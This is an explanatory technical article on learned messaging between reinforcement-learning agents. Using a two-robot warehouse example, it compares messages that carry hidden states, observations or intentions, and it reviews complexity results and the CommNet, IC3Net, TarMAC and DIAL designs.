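# What learned messages between agents should carry: internal states, observations or intentions

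## Agents, observations, memory and messages

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is any program that takes in sensor readings and picks actions, such as a robot or car controller, a video game player, or an assistant built on a language model. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training changes the agents so that they collect more of it. Most agents see only part of their surroundings, so one often lacks a fact that another has. Messages can supply these missing facts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, list observations, goals, intentions and strategies among the things agents exchange.

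At first, engineers wrote the message formats by hand. Later systems learn them, usually by adjusting the sender until the team does better at its task. Someone still has to decide whether a message should carry the sender's internal memory, something it has observed, or what it is about to do. That choice affects how much the receiver can learn and whether a partner from outside the original team can understand the message.

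### Two robots and a door

In an example warehouse, two robots, A and B, deliver parcels to two loading bays. Bay 2 is in the open, but bay 1 is behind a door that only A's camera covers. Each bay fits one robot at a time. The pair earns a point for every parcel delivered and loses a little for every second of waiting. B therefore lacks information about whether bay 1 is reachable and which bay A is about to take.

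A could send "the door is shut", which reports an observation, or "I am going to bay 2", which states an intention. It could also send a vector of 128 numbers copied from the memory of its neural network. The vector may carry both of those facts and others, such as the last turn A took and how long ago it saw the door. But nobody specified what each number stands for, and B can use the vector only if its own network has been trained to interpret it. The English sentences are for human readers. In a trained system, the door report might be a single bit and the intention might be the index of a bay.

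B might also learn something without a message, by watching A turn towards bay 2. *A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2024) distinguishes such communication through ordinary actions from explicit messages, which are sent separately from the agent's actions in the world. The question of what a message should carry arises only for explicit messages.

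### The decision problem in symbols

The usual formal model of the warehouse is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for a team whose members share one reward but not one view. Notation varies from paper to paper; one common form is the tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, P, {Ωᵢ}, O, R⟩, where

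- I is the set of agents, in this case the two robots;
- S is the set of states of the world, each one fixing where the robots and parcels are and whether the door is open;
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, such as driving forward or waiting;
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s turns into state s′ when the agents together take the joint action a;
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and O(o | a, s′) is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation o after action a has led to s′;
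- R(s, a) is the reward, the same for everyone.

The team aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards over T time steps. Zhu and colleagues add a set M of possible messages to allow explicit communication, and call the result a Dec-POMDP-Comm. The definition does not restrict what a message in M may mean.

An *observation* oₜ is what one agent's sensors give it at time step t. The agent's *history* is the record of its observations and actions so far, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, together with any messages it has received. A *policy* is the rule that turns the history into the next action, or into a probability for each possible action. B's policy can depend only on B's history. If that history contains no information about the door, B has to choose the same way whether the door is open or shut.

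This restriction makes the problem much harder. Planning for a single agent that sees the full state is complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. With a partial view, the single-agent problem becomes PSPACE-complete. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents, each holding its own partial view, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (given a horizon shorter than the number of states). No polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist, and exact methods probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Memory is part of the difficulty. A lone agent can summarize its history as a *belief*, a probability for each possible state of the world, and plan from that. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that a team does not generally have such a single estimate. B's best move depends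 on both the door and what A has seen, because what A has seen determines what A will do.

Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even the combined observation histories of all agents may not be enough to identify the state. If a conveyor behind bay 2 has jammed out of view of both robots' cameras, the robots can't learn of the jam directly by sharing their observations.

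### Memory and the message loop

An agent's history grows with every step, but a neural network of fixed size cannot take in an ever longer list. Most learning agents therefore use a recurrent network, which keeps a vector of fixed length and updates it at each step from the old vector and the new observation. This vector, the 128 numbers in the example, is the agent's *hidden state*, hₜ. Through training, the network learns to keep information that helps the agent earn reward and discard the rest. Agents built on language models have a readable counterpart to the hidden state. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023), the models' input limit ruled out keeping the full interaction history, so each agent maintained a written belief state and revised it after every observation. For instance, once agent Alpha had inspected a bomb, the entry for that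 bomb's sequence changed from unknown to red and stayed red until a further update.

One time step in the warehouse then runs as follows, with a channel that takes one step to deliver.

1. A observes: its camera and wheel sensors return oₜ.
2. A updates its memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), where f is the recurrent network.
3. A sends a message mₜ, which a function g computes.
4. A receives m′ₜ₋₁, the message B sent one step earlier.
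5. A acts: its policy π picks aₜ from hₜ and m′ₜ₋₁.

B does the same in parallel. The kinds of message differ in the input to g. If g takes hₜ, the message comes from the internal state. If it takes oₜ or a sequence of past observations, the message is a report of observations. To send an intention, g needs a planned action or path, so the agent must plan before it sends the message.

The delay affects the kinds of message differently. If A first sees the shut door at step 5, B can respond at step 6, when the door will probably still be shut. But a message giving A's action for step 5 would reach B after A had already taken it, so a message about A's intentions is useful only if it covers at least one step further ahead. Not every system has this delay. In the general procedure that Zhu and colleagues set out, agents exchange and process messages before they act in the same step. Work on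 emergent language uses the next-step timing. In that work, agents build up a symbolic code from scratch and emit each symbol alongside a physical action. Physical radio links also add delay.

### How the agents came to be trained

A learned message has only the meaning that training gave it, so it matters a great deal whether the sender and receiver trained together. Three training arrangements cover most cases.

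With *shared parameters*, A and B run copies of one network with the same weights. They still behave differently because their sensors give them different observations. Sharing parameters suits robots with the same sensors, motors and network design, and it leaves fewer weights to learn. It also gives A's and B's hidden states the same layout, so if the 40th number tends to rise in A when a door is shut, it does in B too.

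With *separate networks trained together*, each robot has its own weights, but both learn in the same warehouse at the same time. Their hidden states may not resemble each other, but B's network can still learn to interpret A's messages well because it adapts to them over thousands of episodes.

*Fully independent training* means that A and B come from separate training runs, perhaps at different companies, and first meet at the loading bays, so each is an unseen partner to the other. Researchers simulate this with cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate runs.

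Zhu and colleagues classify 41 published methods by training scheme, and their categories map onto the three arrangements like this:

| Arrangement | Category in the survey | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | Parameter sharing | 23 |
| Separate networks trained together | Individual parameters, with a central unit that collects everyone's experience | 6 |
| Separate networks trained together | Concurrent: each agent keeps its own record of everyone's experience | 2 |
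| Separate networks trained together | Fully decentralised: each agent learns from its own experience only | 10 |
| Fully independent training | No category | – |

Agents in the ten "fully decentralised" methods keep their experience to themselves, but the name can mislead because they learn in one shared world and continually adapt to each other. More than half of the methods also give every agent the same weights. A good result for a message under any of these schemes therefore shows that it works between agents that already share a code. Chen and colleagues report that discrete protocols often failed without a shared code, because independently trained agents could not interpret one another's messages.

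The survey classes 24 of the 41 methods as differentiable, meaning that the training signal also passes from agent to agent. When B makes a mistake, backpropagation (the procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error) runs from B's action back through the message and into A's network, and A's weights change to make the next message more useful to B. If only the task's reward or loss shapes the message, the method is *end-to-end training*, and nothing requires the message to mean anything to a third party.

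### How surveys sort message content

Zhu and colleagues also sort the 41 methods by what the messages contain. In 37 of them, the messages carry "existing knowledge", such as past observations and earlier movements, normally in compressed form. In the other four, they carry "imagined future knowledge", which means intended actions and plans.

The four methods in the second group vary in what they communicate. ATOC sends intended actions. NeurComm and IP send what the survey calls a policy fingerprint, the probability the sender currently gives to each of its possible actions. In IS, the sender uses a learned model of the environment and of the other agents' behavior to generate a sequence of future observations and actions, which it then sends. An earlier version of the survey, *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022), had 28 methods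 in the first group and the same four in the second, so all nine methods added since then are in the first group.

The 37 to 4 split counts what researchers had built by 2023, not which content works better. A memory vector takes little extra computation to send because the network already produces it, whereas future information, according to the survey, often requires an estimated model of the environment. The split is also too coarse for a designer choosing between internal states, observations and intentions. "Existing knowledge" covers both MADDPG-M, whose agents send their observations without any encoding, and CommNet, whose messages are hidden layers of the network. In the warehouse example, "the door is shut" and the 128 numbers would fall into the same category.

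*A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes a finer division, into observation, belief and intention. An observation is the raw, local signal, often summarised because much raw input is redundant. A belief is what the agent infers about the parts of the world it cannot see. In the survey's example, an agent notices scattered leaves and tree trunks and concludes that there is enough wood nearby. An intention is a planned action or subgoal, which teammates can use to avoid duplicating work or competing for the same resource. Belief is a useful addition because some messages are neither sensor readings nor plans. If A last passed the door ten minutes ago and reports that "the door is probably still shut", B ought to treat that with more caution than a fresh report.

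The distinction between reporting and announcing predates learned communication. Speech act theory, which underlies the hand-written agent languages, separates *representatives*, which assert that something is true, from *commissives*, which commit the speaker to a future action. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses these categories to code the free-form dialogue of language-model agents. "The door is shut" is a representative, and "I am going to bay 2" is a commissive, at least if A is bound to keep to it. The vector of 128 numbers is neither, because no convention determines what it asserts or promises.

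In practice, messages often combine these kinds of content. Zhu and colleagues observe in their earlier survey that designers usually encode intentions together with local observations, since a plan makes little sense apart from the situation it responds to. NeurComm's agents send their local states, action probabilities and belief states together. Papers also label the kinds differently. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (2023) gives its planning agents templates for sharing progress, intent and belief, of which the last two are the main ones. In what it calls belief sharing, an agent passes on the scene it has just seen, which Hu and colleagues would class as an observation. The receiver treats a belief message as though it had seen the objects itself, and updates its estimate of where they are. After an intent message, it avoids the sub-goal the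 sender has claimed.

A hidden state can also contain a plan. A's policy chooses its next action from hₜ and any incoming message, so anything in A's history that makes it more likely to choose bay 2 must already be present in hₜ in some form. Whether B can extract that information depends on how the two agents trained.

The term "hidden state" usually refers to a memory vector, but in *DMCA*, a paper on steering robots through crowded spaces, it refers to a robot's goal position, preferred speed and heading. These quantities are hidden only in the sense that neighbours cannot observe them, as they can the robot's position, velocity and radius. When Arul, Bedi and Manocha (2022) write that an agent "communicates their intents by transferring their hidden state", they mean that it sends these three quantities to a neighbour that asks for them, rather than the contents of its memory.

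## What each kind of message can add in principle

If sending messages carries no penalty, and messages arrive instantly and can be of any length, a team cannot do better than to share every observation. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) proves this for agents that share one reward. Each agent sends its latest observation at every time step, so all of them hold the same record of what anyone has observed. Messages that carry hidden states or intentions can improve on this only where one of the proof's assumptions fails.

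### Why nothing beats full sharing

The proof shows that a team with the full record can imitate any other team. For the two warehouse robots it runs as follows.

1. Take any rival scheme, meaning a rule for what each robot sends and a rule for how it acts. The messages may be summaries, silence or even lies. Call the scheme's expected reward K.
2. Make the robots send their raw observations instead. After each exchange, both hold the joint record of everything A and B have observed.
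3. From this record, A can work out what B would have sent at step 0 under the rival scheme, because A knows what B observed and knows B's sending rule. With the messages of step 0 in hand, A can do the same for step 1, and so on up to the present.
4. A now knows what its own history would have been under the rival scheme, and takes the action that the rival rule assigns to that history. B does the same. The team behaves exactly as the rival team would have, and earns K.

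Full sharing can therefore match every rival, and the best policy that uses the full record may do better.

Because both robots hold the same record, one imaginary controller could hold it too and pick both robots' actions. Conversely, each robot can run the controller's policy and carry out its own part. The team's problem thus becomes a single-agent problem with a partial view, and its complexity falls from nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP) to PSPACE. If the pooled observations always identify the state of the world, it falls further, to P. Pynadath and Tambe's results for three levels of visibility are:

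| | Each agent sees the whole state | Only the pooled observations identify the state | Even the pooled observations may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Messages at a cost | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE |

Messages at a cost leave the worst case where it was, since the cost may be so high that nobody ever sends one.

The proof assumes that the robots share a goal, remember everything, and receive messages without delay or error. They must also have the same model of the warehouse, and each must know that the other has it. Step 3 also requires A to know B's rules, which is reasonable if one designer wrote both sets of rules but fails if B is an unseen partner whose rules A doesn't know.

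*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) reaches a similar conclusion for the case where every message reduces the agents' reward by the same amount. It also assumes that the agents' current observations, put together, identify the state. Under these assumptions, no message language gives a higher value than the language of observations, and an agent that sends anything need only send its latest observation. An earlier version of the result, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2003), also required each agent's movements and sensor readings to be independent of the other's, but the 2004 proof does not.

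Both assumptions can fail in the warehouse. If message length is penalized, a robot may do better to send only one coordinate of its position, or its distance from a known landmark. And if A saw the door a minute ago but now faces a wall, the current camera views no longer identify the state, so B needs an older observation from A instead of the latest one.

### What a hidden state can add

A's hidden state comes from the update hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ). Applying the update from the first step to the present makes hₜ a function of A's history, which can be written τₜ. A result called the *data processing inequality* limits what such a function can contain. Let I(s; τₜ) be the mutual information between the state of the world s and the history, that is, the number of bits by which knowing the history reduces uncertainty about the state. Then

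I(s; hₜ) ≤ I(s; τₜ).

To see why, split the information that τₜ and hₜ jointly give about s in two ways:

I(s; τₜ, hₜ) = I(s; τₜ) + I(s; hₜ | τₜ) = I(s; hₜ) + I(s; τₜ | hₜ).

The term I(s; hₜ | τₜ) is zero because the history already determines the hidden state, and I(s; τₜ | hₜ) cannot be negative. So I(s; hₜ) is at most I(s; τₜ). Processing cannot "create information out of thin air" (*Divergence, Entropy, Information*, 2017). Even if B already has some information of its own, A's hidden state can't add more to it than A's history would.

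Suppose the door is equally likely to be open or shut, and A has seen it clearly. A's history then holds one bit of information about the door. If the best guess from A's hidden state is right nine times in ten, whether the door is open or shut, the hidden state holds 0.53 bits. If the network has discarded all information about the door, the hidden state holds zero bits.

The inequality treats the network's weights as fixed and known, but in practice they reflect training. A robot that has spent months in the warehouse may have learned that bay 1 is usually shut in the mornings, and sending its hidden state could give some of this knowledge to a newcomer that has only today's observations. This is consistent with the inequality because the knowledge came from earlier observations, but a fair comparison has to include the training data in the "history".

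A hidden state stays short as the history grows, and it saves the receiver computation. Mutual information does not account for this saved computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. The paper's alternative, *predictive V-information*, measures how much a message improves the best prediction available from V, a fixed set of prediction methods that the receiver can run. By this measure, computation can "create usable information", and the data processing inequality no longer holds.

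For instance, suppose each press of a button opens a shut door or shuts an open one. Presses come at random, with probability one half at each step, and A has recorded whether anyone pressed the button at every step. The door's position depends on whether the total number of presses is odd or even. B receives the whole record, but its network can only form a weighted sum of the entries and turn the sum into a probability. Each entry taken alone is unrelated to the answer, so no choice of weights predicts the door better than a coin toss, and B can't use the one bit of information the record contains about the door. If A's network has tracked in its hidden state whether the total is odd or even, and A sends that state, B can read the answer from a single number.

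Sending the hidden state works only if B's network has learned where to find the number in it. Otherwise, B may get less usable information from it than from the raw record.

### What an intention can add

Now suppose that B has A's full history and wants to know which bay A will choose next. What an announcement could still tell B is the uncertainty that remains in A's action a once the history is known. Its measure is the conditional entropy

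H(a | τ) = −Σ p(τ) Σ p(a | τ) log₂ p(a | τ),

where the outer sum runs over histories and the inner one over actions. If B knows A's policy, and the policy assigns one definite action to each history, this is zero. B can compute A's choice for itself, and "I am going to bay 2" is not news.

If B is unsure of A's policy π, the remaining uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(a | τ) = H(a | τ, π) + I(a; π | τ).

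The term H(a | τ, π) is A's own randomness, which would remain even if B knew the policy exactly. The term I(a; π | τ) comes from B's ignorance of the policy. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be running a program that always fills bay 1 first or one that always fills bay 2 first. B is then one bit short of knowing A's choice, entirely because it doesn't know the policy. After a few deliveries, B will have seen which program A runs, and announcements will add nothing. If A instead tosses a coin before each delivery, B is also one bit short, and will remain so however many deliveries it watches.

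*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) shows that, in its model of communicating teams, a team whose actions are planned can do as well with deterministic choices as with random ones. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often still choose at random, because many algorithms train a policy that assigns probabilities to actions and samples from them. For an announcement of its action to be useful, A has to sample the action before sending the message and then take that action.

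If agent A finds its route by a long search, agent B could in principle repeat the search from A's history and program, but receiving the route takes far less computation. Goldman and Zilberstein list commitments, which they define as constraints on the sender's future behaviour, among the messages that might make a team's problem easier to solve. Under their assumptions, commitments can't raise the best achievable reward above what observations allow.

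The entropy gives the number of bits an announcement can carry, but it doesn't measure whether those bits are useful. If both bays had room for two robots, knowing where A was going would not help B.

### Two cases with numbers

**(a) Only one robot sees the part.** One of the two bays holds a part, with equal probability. A can see which, and B has one attempt to fetch it. If B goes to bay 1 with probability q, it succeeds with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 for every q. No convention can improve on this, because B knows nothing about where the part is. A one-bit message from A naming the bay raises the probability of success to 1.

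A hidden state can do as well as that bit, but no better. If the best guess of the part's location from the hidden state is right nine times in ten, success is 0.9. A's intention doesn't help B if A plans to stay at its charger wherever the part is. If A instead plans to wait beside the part, B can infer from "I am going to bay 1" that A has seen the part there, and success is again 1.

**(b) Both robots see everything.** Each robot must now pick one of two bays, and they succeed only if they pick different ones. If both choose by tossing a coin, they succeed with probability 1/2. Sending observations doesn't help, since each robot already has the other's. But if A tosses its coin, announces the result and keeps to it, and B takes the other bay, they always succeed.

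Better training may not help. If both robots run the same network on the same complete view, and no input tells them which robot they are, both choose bay 1 with the same probability p. They then succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. Adding a robot number to the input removes this limit, because the network can then learn that robot 1 takes bay 1 and robot 2 takes bay 2.

With a fixed convention such as "A takes bay 1", the robots always succeed without a message, so A's announcement helps only to the extent that A might not follow the convention. Suppose A follows it with probability c and otherwise tosses a coin. B's best choice is bay 2, which succeeds with probability (1 + c)/2. If A announces its choice, the success rate rises to 1, a gain of (1 − c)/2. The gain is 1/2 with no convention, 0.1 when c is 0.8, and zero when A always follows the convention.

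Pynadath and Tambe found that communication makes no difference to performance when each agent sees the whole state. Case (b) seems to contradict this, but their result assumes that someone picks the best pair of policies for the team as a whole, which already settles who goes where. Goldman and Zilberstein say that their agents "can share information fully at the off-line planning stage". Two robots from different companies have had no such stage. The announcement in case (b) also relies on a small convention, that A speaks and B gives way; if both announce and both revise, they can collide again.

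Researchers knew about this problem before agents learned their messages. Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* studies how to coordinate the policies of individual agents when every agent sees the full state. His *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* proposes adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the world, so that agents can take it into account when they plan. For the two robots, the mechanism's state might record whether they have already settled who takes which bay.

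### Which sharing patterns keep planning tractable

Full sharing is rarely possible, and partial sharing can leave the team's problem as hard as before. Liu and colleagues identify which patterns of sharing avoid this. In their model, a fixed protocol shares some information at every step, and the agents then learn what else to share, with a penalty for sharing more. The messages consist of past observations and actions, so the results don't cover learned vectors or announced plans.

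The central condition is whether an agent affected by another's action knows what the other knew when it acted. Suppose A sees that the door to bay 1 is shut and parks a pallet in front of it, and B later comes across the pallet. The team's information structure is *quasi-classical* if B by then has all the information A had when it acted, and *strictly* quasi-classical if B also knows the action. If B lacks some of A's information, the structure is *non-classical*. What B can infer about the door from the pallet then depends on A's policy, so a planner would have to consider every policy A might have followed.

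Liu and colleagues proved that each of the following can make planning intractable, even when the pooled observations are informative about the state. (An NP-hard problem is one for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method, and most researchers believe none exists.)

| Feature of the team | Finding a good joint policy |
|---|---|
| The fixed protocol leaves the structure non-classical | PSPACE-hard, even for a near-optimal policy |
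| An agent uses private information to decide what to send | NP-hard for an optimal policy |
| Agents may share or use past actions that had no effect on the world | NP-hard for an optimal policy |
| The other agents' combined sensors may miss the effects of an agent's action | PSPACE-hard, even for a near-optimal policy |

The second row affects many common practices. A rule such as "send the door reading whenever the door has changed" uses private information, so B learns something even when no message arrives. Liu and colleagues avoid this by basing the decision about what to send only on what everyone already knows. "Send the door reading every tenth step" would qualify. The reading itself can still be private. The drawback is that a robot may then report an unchanged door and stay silent about one that has just shut.

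With all four features excluded, Liu and colleagues give planning and learning methods that run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The guarantee covers eight fixed protocols, most of them under further conditions:

| Fixed protocol | Further condition |
|---|---|
| All agents share observations one step late, and actions one step late, two steps late or never (three protocols) | One agent at a time controls the state and rewards are additive; or each agent has its own separate part of the world, with separate rewards and message costs; or, unless actions come two steps late, each agent's observation reveals those of the agents before it in some order |
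| One agent controls the state and shares its observations at once, and its actions one step late, two steps late or never; the others share observations after a fixed delay (three protocols) | Rewards are additive |
| No agent's actions affect the state, and all share observations after a fixed delay | Rewards are additive |
| One of two agents shares observations at once and the other one step late; both share actions one step late | None |

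Rewards are additive when the team's reward is a sum of terms that each depend on the state and one agent's action. The reward in case (b) is not additive, because the value of taking bay 1 depends on what the other robot does. For such tasks, only the last protocol and the version of the first row with nested observations keep the guarantee. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so other patterns may also be tractable.

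Liu and colleagues also tested their learning method on two small benchmarks, with a one-step delay as the fixed protocol and 20 random seeds. In Dectiger, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. Over ten steps they scored 3.31 with no extra sharing, 3.69 when extra sharing carried a small penalty, which was deducted from the score, and 3.87 with full sharing and no penalty. This is the order the theory predicts. In Grid3x3, where two agents try to meet on a small grid, full sharing scored highest over four steps, but over ten it scored 0.15, against 0.73 with no extra sharing and 1.03 with a small penalty on sharing. Extra information without a penalty cannot lower the best achievable reward, because agents can always ignore it, so the drop must come from the learning procedure. Perhaps a longer shared record gives the procedure more situations to distinguish.

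## How a hidden state is turned into a message

The function g turns the 128 numbers in A's hidden state into a message. It can copy them unchanged or multiply them by a learned matrix, usually to get a shorter vector. Alternatively, the network can have a separate output layer for messages, next to the one that picks actions. Four designs from 2016 to 2018 cover these options, and researchers still use them as baselines.

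### Copying the memory: CommNet and IC3Net

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet. Agent i receives the average of the other agents' hidden states,

cᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ hⱼ, summed over all agents j other than i,

and uses it to update its own state:

hᵢ′ = σ(H hᵢ + C cᵢ).

Here N is the number of agents, H and C are learned matrices, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Dividing by N − 1 lets agents join or leave without changing the scale of the input. In the simplest version the network resets at every time step, so hᵢ reflects only what the agent sees now. The recurrent versions carry hᵢ forward, so only their messages include memory of earlier steps.

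All agents share one reward and one set of weights. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely, and backpropagation carries gradients from each agent's action through the average to every sender. A's hidden state therefore has to help choose both A's action and the other agents' actions.

The main test was a simulated traffic junction, where each car sees only the cells around it and chooses between gas and brake. A run fails if any cars collide. With LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, CommNet failed in 1.6% of runs, compared with 9.4% without messages. With a simpler recurrent network on a harder map with four junctions, the gap was smaller, with failure rates of 22.5% with messages and 26.9% without.

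IC3Net, from Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, adds a gate zⱼ, which is 1 if agent j sends and 0 if it stays silent:

cᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) C Σ zⱼ hⱼ.

A small network computes the gate from the hidden state. Backpropagation can't pass through a yes-or-no choice, so the gate learns by trial and error with REINFORCE. Each agent also learns from its own reward instead of a team average. In a pursuit game, a stationary prey that earned reward until a predator found it learned to stay silent. Competing predators stopped sending messages once they had reached the prey.

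IC3Net's gate stayed almost fully open when the agents cooperated, so Singh and colleagues fixed it at 1 for the traffic junction. On the medium map, where cars could not see each other, IC3Net succeeded in 89.3% of runs and CommNet in 54.3%. Since both sent ungated hidden states, the gain comes from IC3Net's individual rewards, not from a better message.

### Projecting the memory: TarMAC

Averaging is linear, so multiplying the average by C gives the same result as averaging the vectors C hⱼ. The sender can therefore apply C before sending the message. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) implements CommNet with a linear layer at the sender that outputs 64 numbers.

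When bandwidth is limited, a sender can keep a large memory and still send a short message by projecting its hidden state into fewer dimensions. If it sends the hidden state itself, a shorter message requires a smaller memory, which leaves the sender less information to act on. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, call this a coupled bottleneck.

An average also gives every sender equal weight, whether or not its message concerns the receiver. TarMAC, from Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, uses attention to weight them. From a hidden state of 128 numbers, each sender computes a 16-number key, which the paper calls a signature, and a 32-number value. The receiver computes a 16-number query from its own hidden state. With linear layers, and leaving out constant terms,

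kⱼ = W₁hⱼ, vⱼ = W₂hⱼ, qᵢ = W₃hᵢ.

The receiver compares its query with each key and takes a weighted sum of the values:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/4) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/4), cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

The 4 is the square root of the key length. In one test, four agents searched an image for differently coloured shapes. Agent 4's target was blue. When agent 2 moved past something blue, agent 4 began to give agent 2's messages a high weight, and it later reached the target.

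The agents learn keys, values and queries from the task reward alone. A central critic, a network that receives every agent's hidden state and action during training, estimates how good each joint action was. The resulting gradient passes through the receivers' attention into the senders. An agent can also attend to its own message, so its actions help train that message.

On the hard traffic map, CommNet succeeded in 78.9% of runs. TarMAC succeeded in 84.6% with one round of messages per step and 97.1% with two, so some of its advantage came from the second round.

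### A separate message output: DIAL

The design furthest from the raw memory is as old as CommNet. In DIAL, which Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) presented in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a small two-layer network reads the hidden state and produces two kinds of output. One is a set of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each action. The other is the message mₜ. During training, the receiver gets

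m̂ₜ = logistic(mₜ + noise),

a real number between 0 and 1. In use, it gets 1 if mₜ is positive and 0 otherwise. The noise pushes the network towards values far from the cut-off, so that rounding loses little.

The message output is trained on the receiver's error in predicting reward, which backpropagation carries back across the channel, and has no target of its own. This training signal includes errors at later steps that the message influenced.

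In one task, a prisoner riddle, a random prisoner enters a room each day, can set a light switch, and may declare that everyone has visited. With three prisoners, the agents learned to use the switch after day two to show whether one or two of them had been there. A prisoner can't see that number in the room, so it has to combine the switch's position with its memory of whether it has visited before.

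When agents only need to share part of what they see, the message output doesn't need the agent's memory. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives DIAL a separate message network that reads only the observation, but warns that this split may not work if agents have to communicate a strategy.

| Design | What the sender computes | How the receiver combines messages | What trains the message |
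|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | The hidden state | Equal average, then a matrix | The team's reward, through all agents' actions |
| IC3Net | The hidden state and a gate | Equal average of open senders, then a matrix | Content: individual rewards, through all agents' actions. Gate: the sender's reward, by trial and error |
| TarMAC | A key and a value | Attention-weighted sum | The team's reward as the critic estimates it, through the receivers' attention |
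| DIAL | A separate output, rounded to bits in use | The receiver's network takes the message as an input | The receivers' errors in predicting reward |

### Why the approach spread

None of these designs requires anyone to decide what a message means. The same CommNet code can control agents at a traffic junction or in a battle game, and the agents learn how to use the channel during training in each.

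Backpropagation also gives the sender much better feedback than reward alone. Foerster and colleagues illustrate this with a small game between two agents, A and B. Each sees a random bit, A sends B one bit, and B picks one of two actions. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on whether the sum of the two observed bits and B's action is even or odd. Until B has learned to use A's message, both rewards are equally likely whatever A sends, so trial and error doesn't favor either message. The gradient from B's error depends on what B saw and did each time, and it doesn't cancel out as the rewards do.

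Zhu and colleagues classify all four designs as using parameter sharing, which means any improvement to the code applies to every agent at once. In the prisoner riddle, DIAL with separate weights did only about as well as RIAL, a version that learns messages by trial and error.

### How much of the memory CommNet's agents used

Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded each car's hidden state h at the junction and the vector C h that it contributed to the other cars' states. They plotted both along the two directions in which they varied most. The hidden states spread widely, whereas the transmitted vectors fell into clusters, and many were close to zero. Many of the near-zero vectors came from cars whose hidden states were far from zero, so C had learned to cancel most of what those states contained.

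To find out what the clusters meant, Sukhbaatar and colleagues simulated the junction with only two cars. Vectors from three of the clusters appeared when a car was at a particular place, or at either of two places. These vectors also correlated strongly with the other car braking where this would help avoid a collision.

At this junction, then, little of the memory was worth sending, because the other cars mainly needed to know that a car had reached a certain spot. Averaging the messages also encourages cars to keep irrelevant vectors small, since large ones would blur the useful ones. TarMAC did almost as well on the hard map with the value cut to a single number as with 64, which also suggests that little needed to be sent.

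However, the near-silence saves bandwidth only if the sender applies C. In CommNet's original equations, the receiver applies C after averaging, so each agent still sends its whole hidden state.

Other tasks require each sender to provide more information. In CommNet's lever game, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 must each pull a different lever, and each knows only its own number. An agent can choose a lever by its rank among the five, but to find its rank it needs information about all the other numbers. CommNet agents trained by reward pulled 94% of the available levers, compared with 59% without messages.

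### Averaging against attention as teams grow

An average has a fixed length however many messages go into it, so it may lose information as a team grows. *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (Vanneste, Somers and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing averaging with attention in a one-step game. The game picks two labels from a larger set and gives each agent one of them at random. Each agent must then say how many others have the same label. Messages were hidden states of 16 numbers, and each setting had five training runs. The scores below are the average share of agents that answered correctly.

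| Agents | Possible labels | No messages | Averaging | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.379 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.380 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.379 | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.379 | 0.993 | 0.847 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.149 | 0.930 | 0.858 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.073 | 0.564 | 0.492 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.065 | 0.381 | 0.363 |

Averaging did at least as well in every setting, even when there were more labels than numbers in the message. To see how, Vanneste and colleagues looked at a smaller case with three agents, eight labels and four-number messages. The agents used only two of the four numbers. From label to label, one grew roughly exponentially and the other logarithmically.

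The curve keeps the averages distinct. If the labels were evenly spaced at 1, 2, 3, labels 1 and 3 would have the same average as two copies of label 2. With powers of two, every pair has a different sum and so a different average. In the learned code, all pairs of labels had clearly separate averages except for two pairs whose averages nearly coincided.

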